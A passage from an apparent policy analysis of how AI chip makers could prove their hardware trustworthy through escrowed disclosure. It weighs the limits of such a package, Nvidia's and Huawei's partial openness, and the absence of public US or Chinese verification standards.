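The package would still miss a hidden function that looked like an ordinary bug, and it would not cover the H200's memory unless Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also took part. Choosing the escrow institution would be difficult too, because Switzerland is a less obvious host than it once seemed, given that Crypto AG also benefited from Swiss neutrality.

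No company appears to have publicly offered this package for an AI accelerator. Nvidia has published the source code of its Fleet Intelligence agent and part of its Linux driver, but the firmware inside the GPU remains closed. Huawei announced in 2025 that it would open the main software for its Ascend chips, but buyers could not use that software to check the silicon either. The seller would bear most of the cost and risk its secrets, so it would want some assurance that good results would lead to sales. Neither Beijing nor Washington appears to have said publicly what evidence it would accept about the other country's AI chips.
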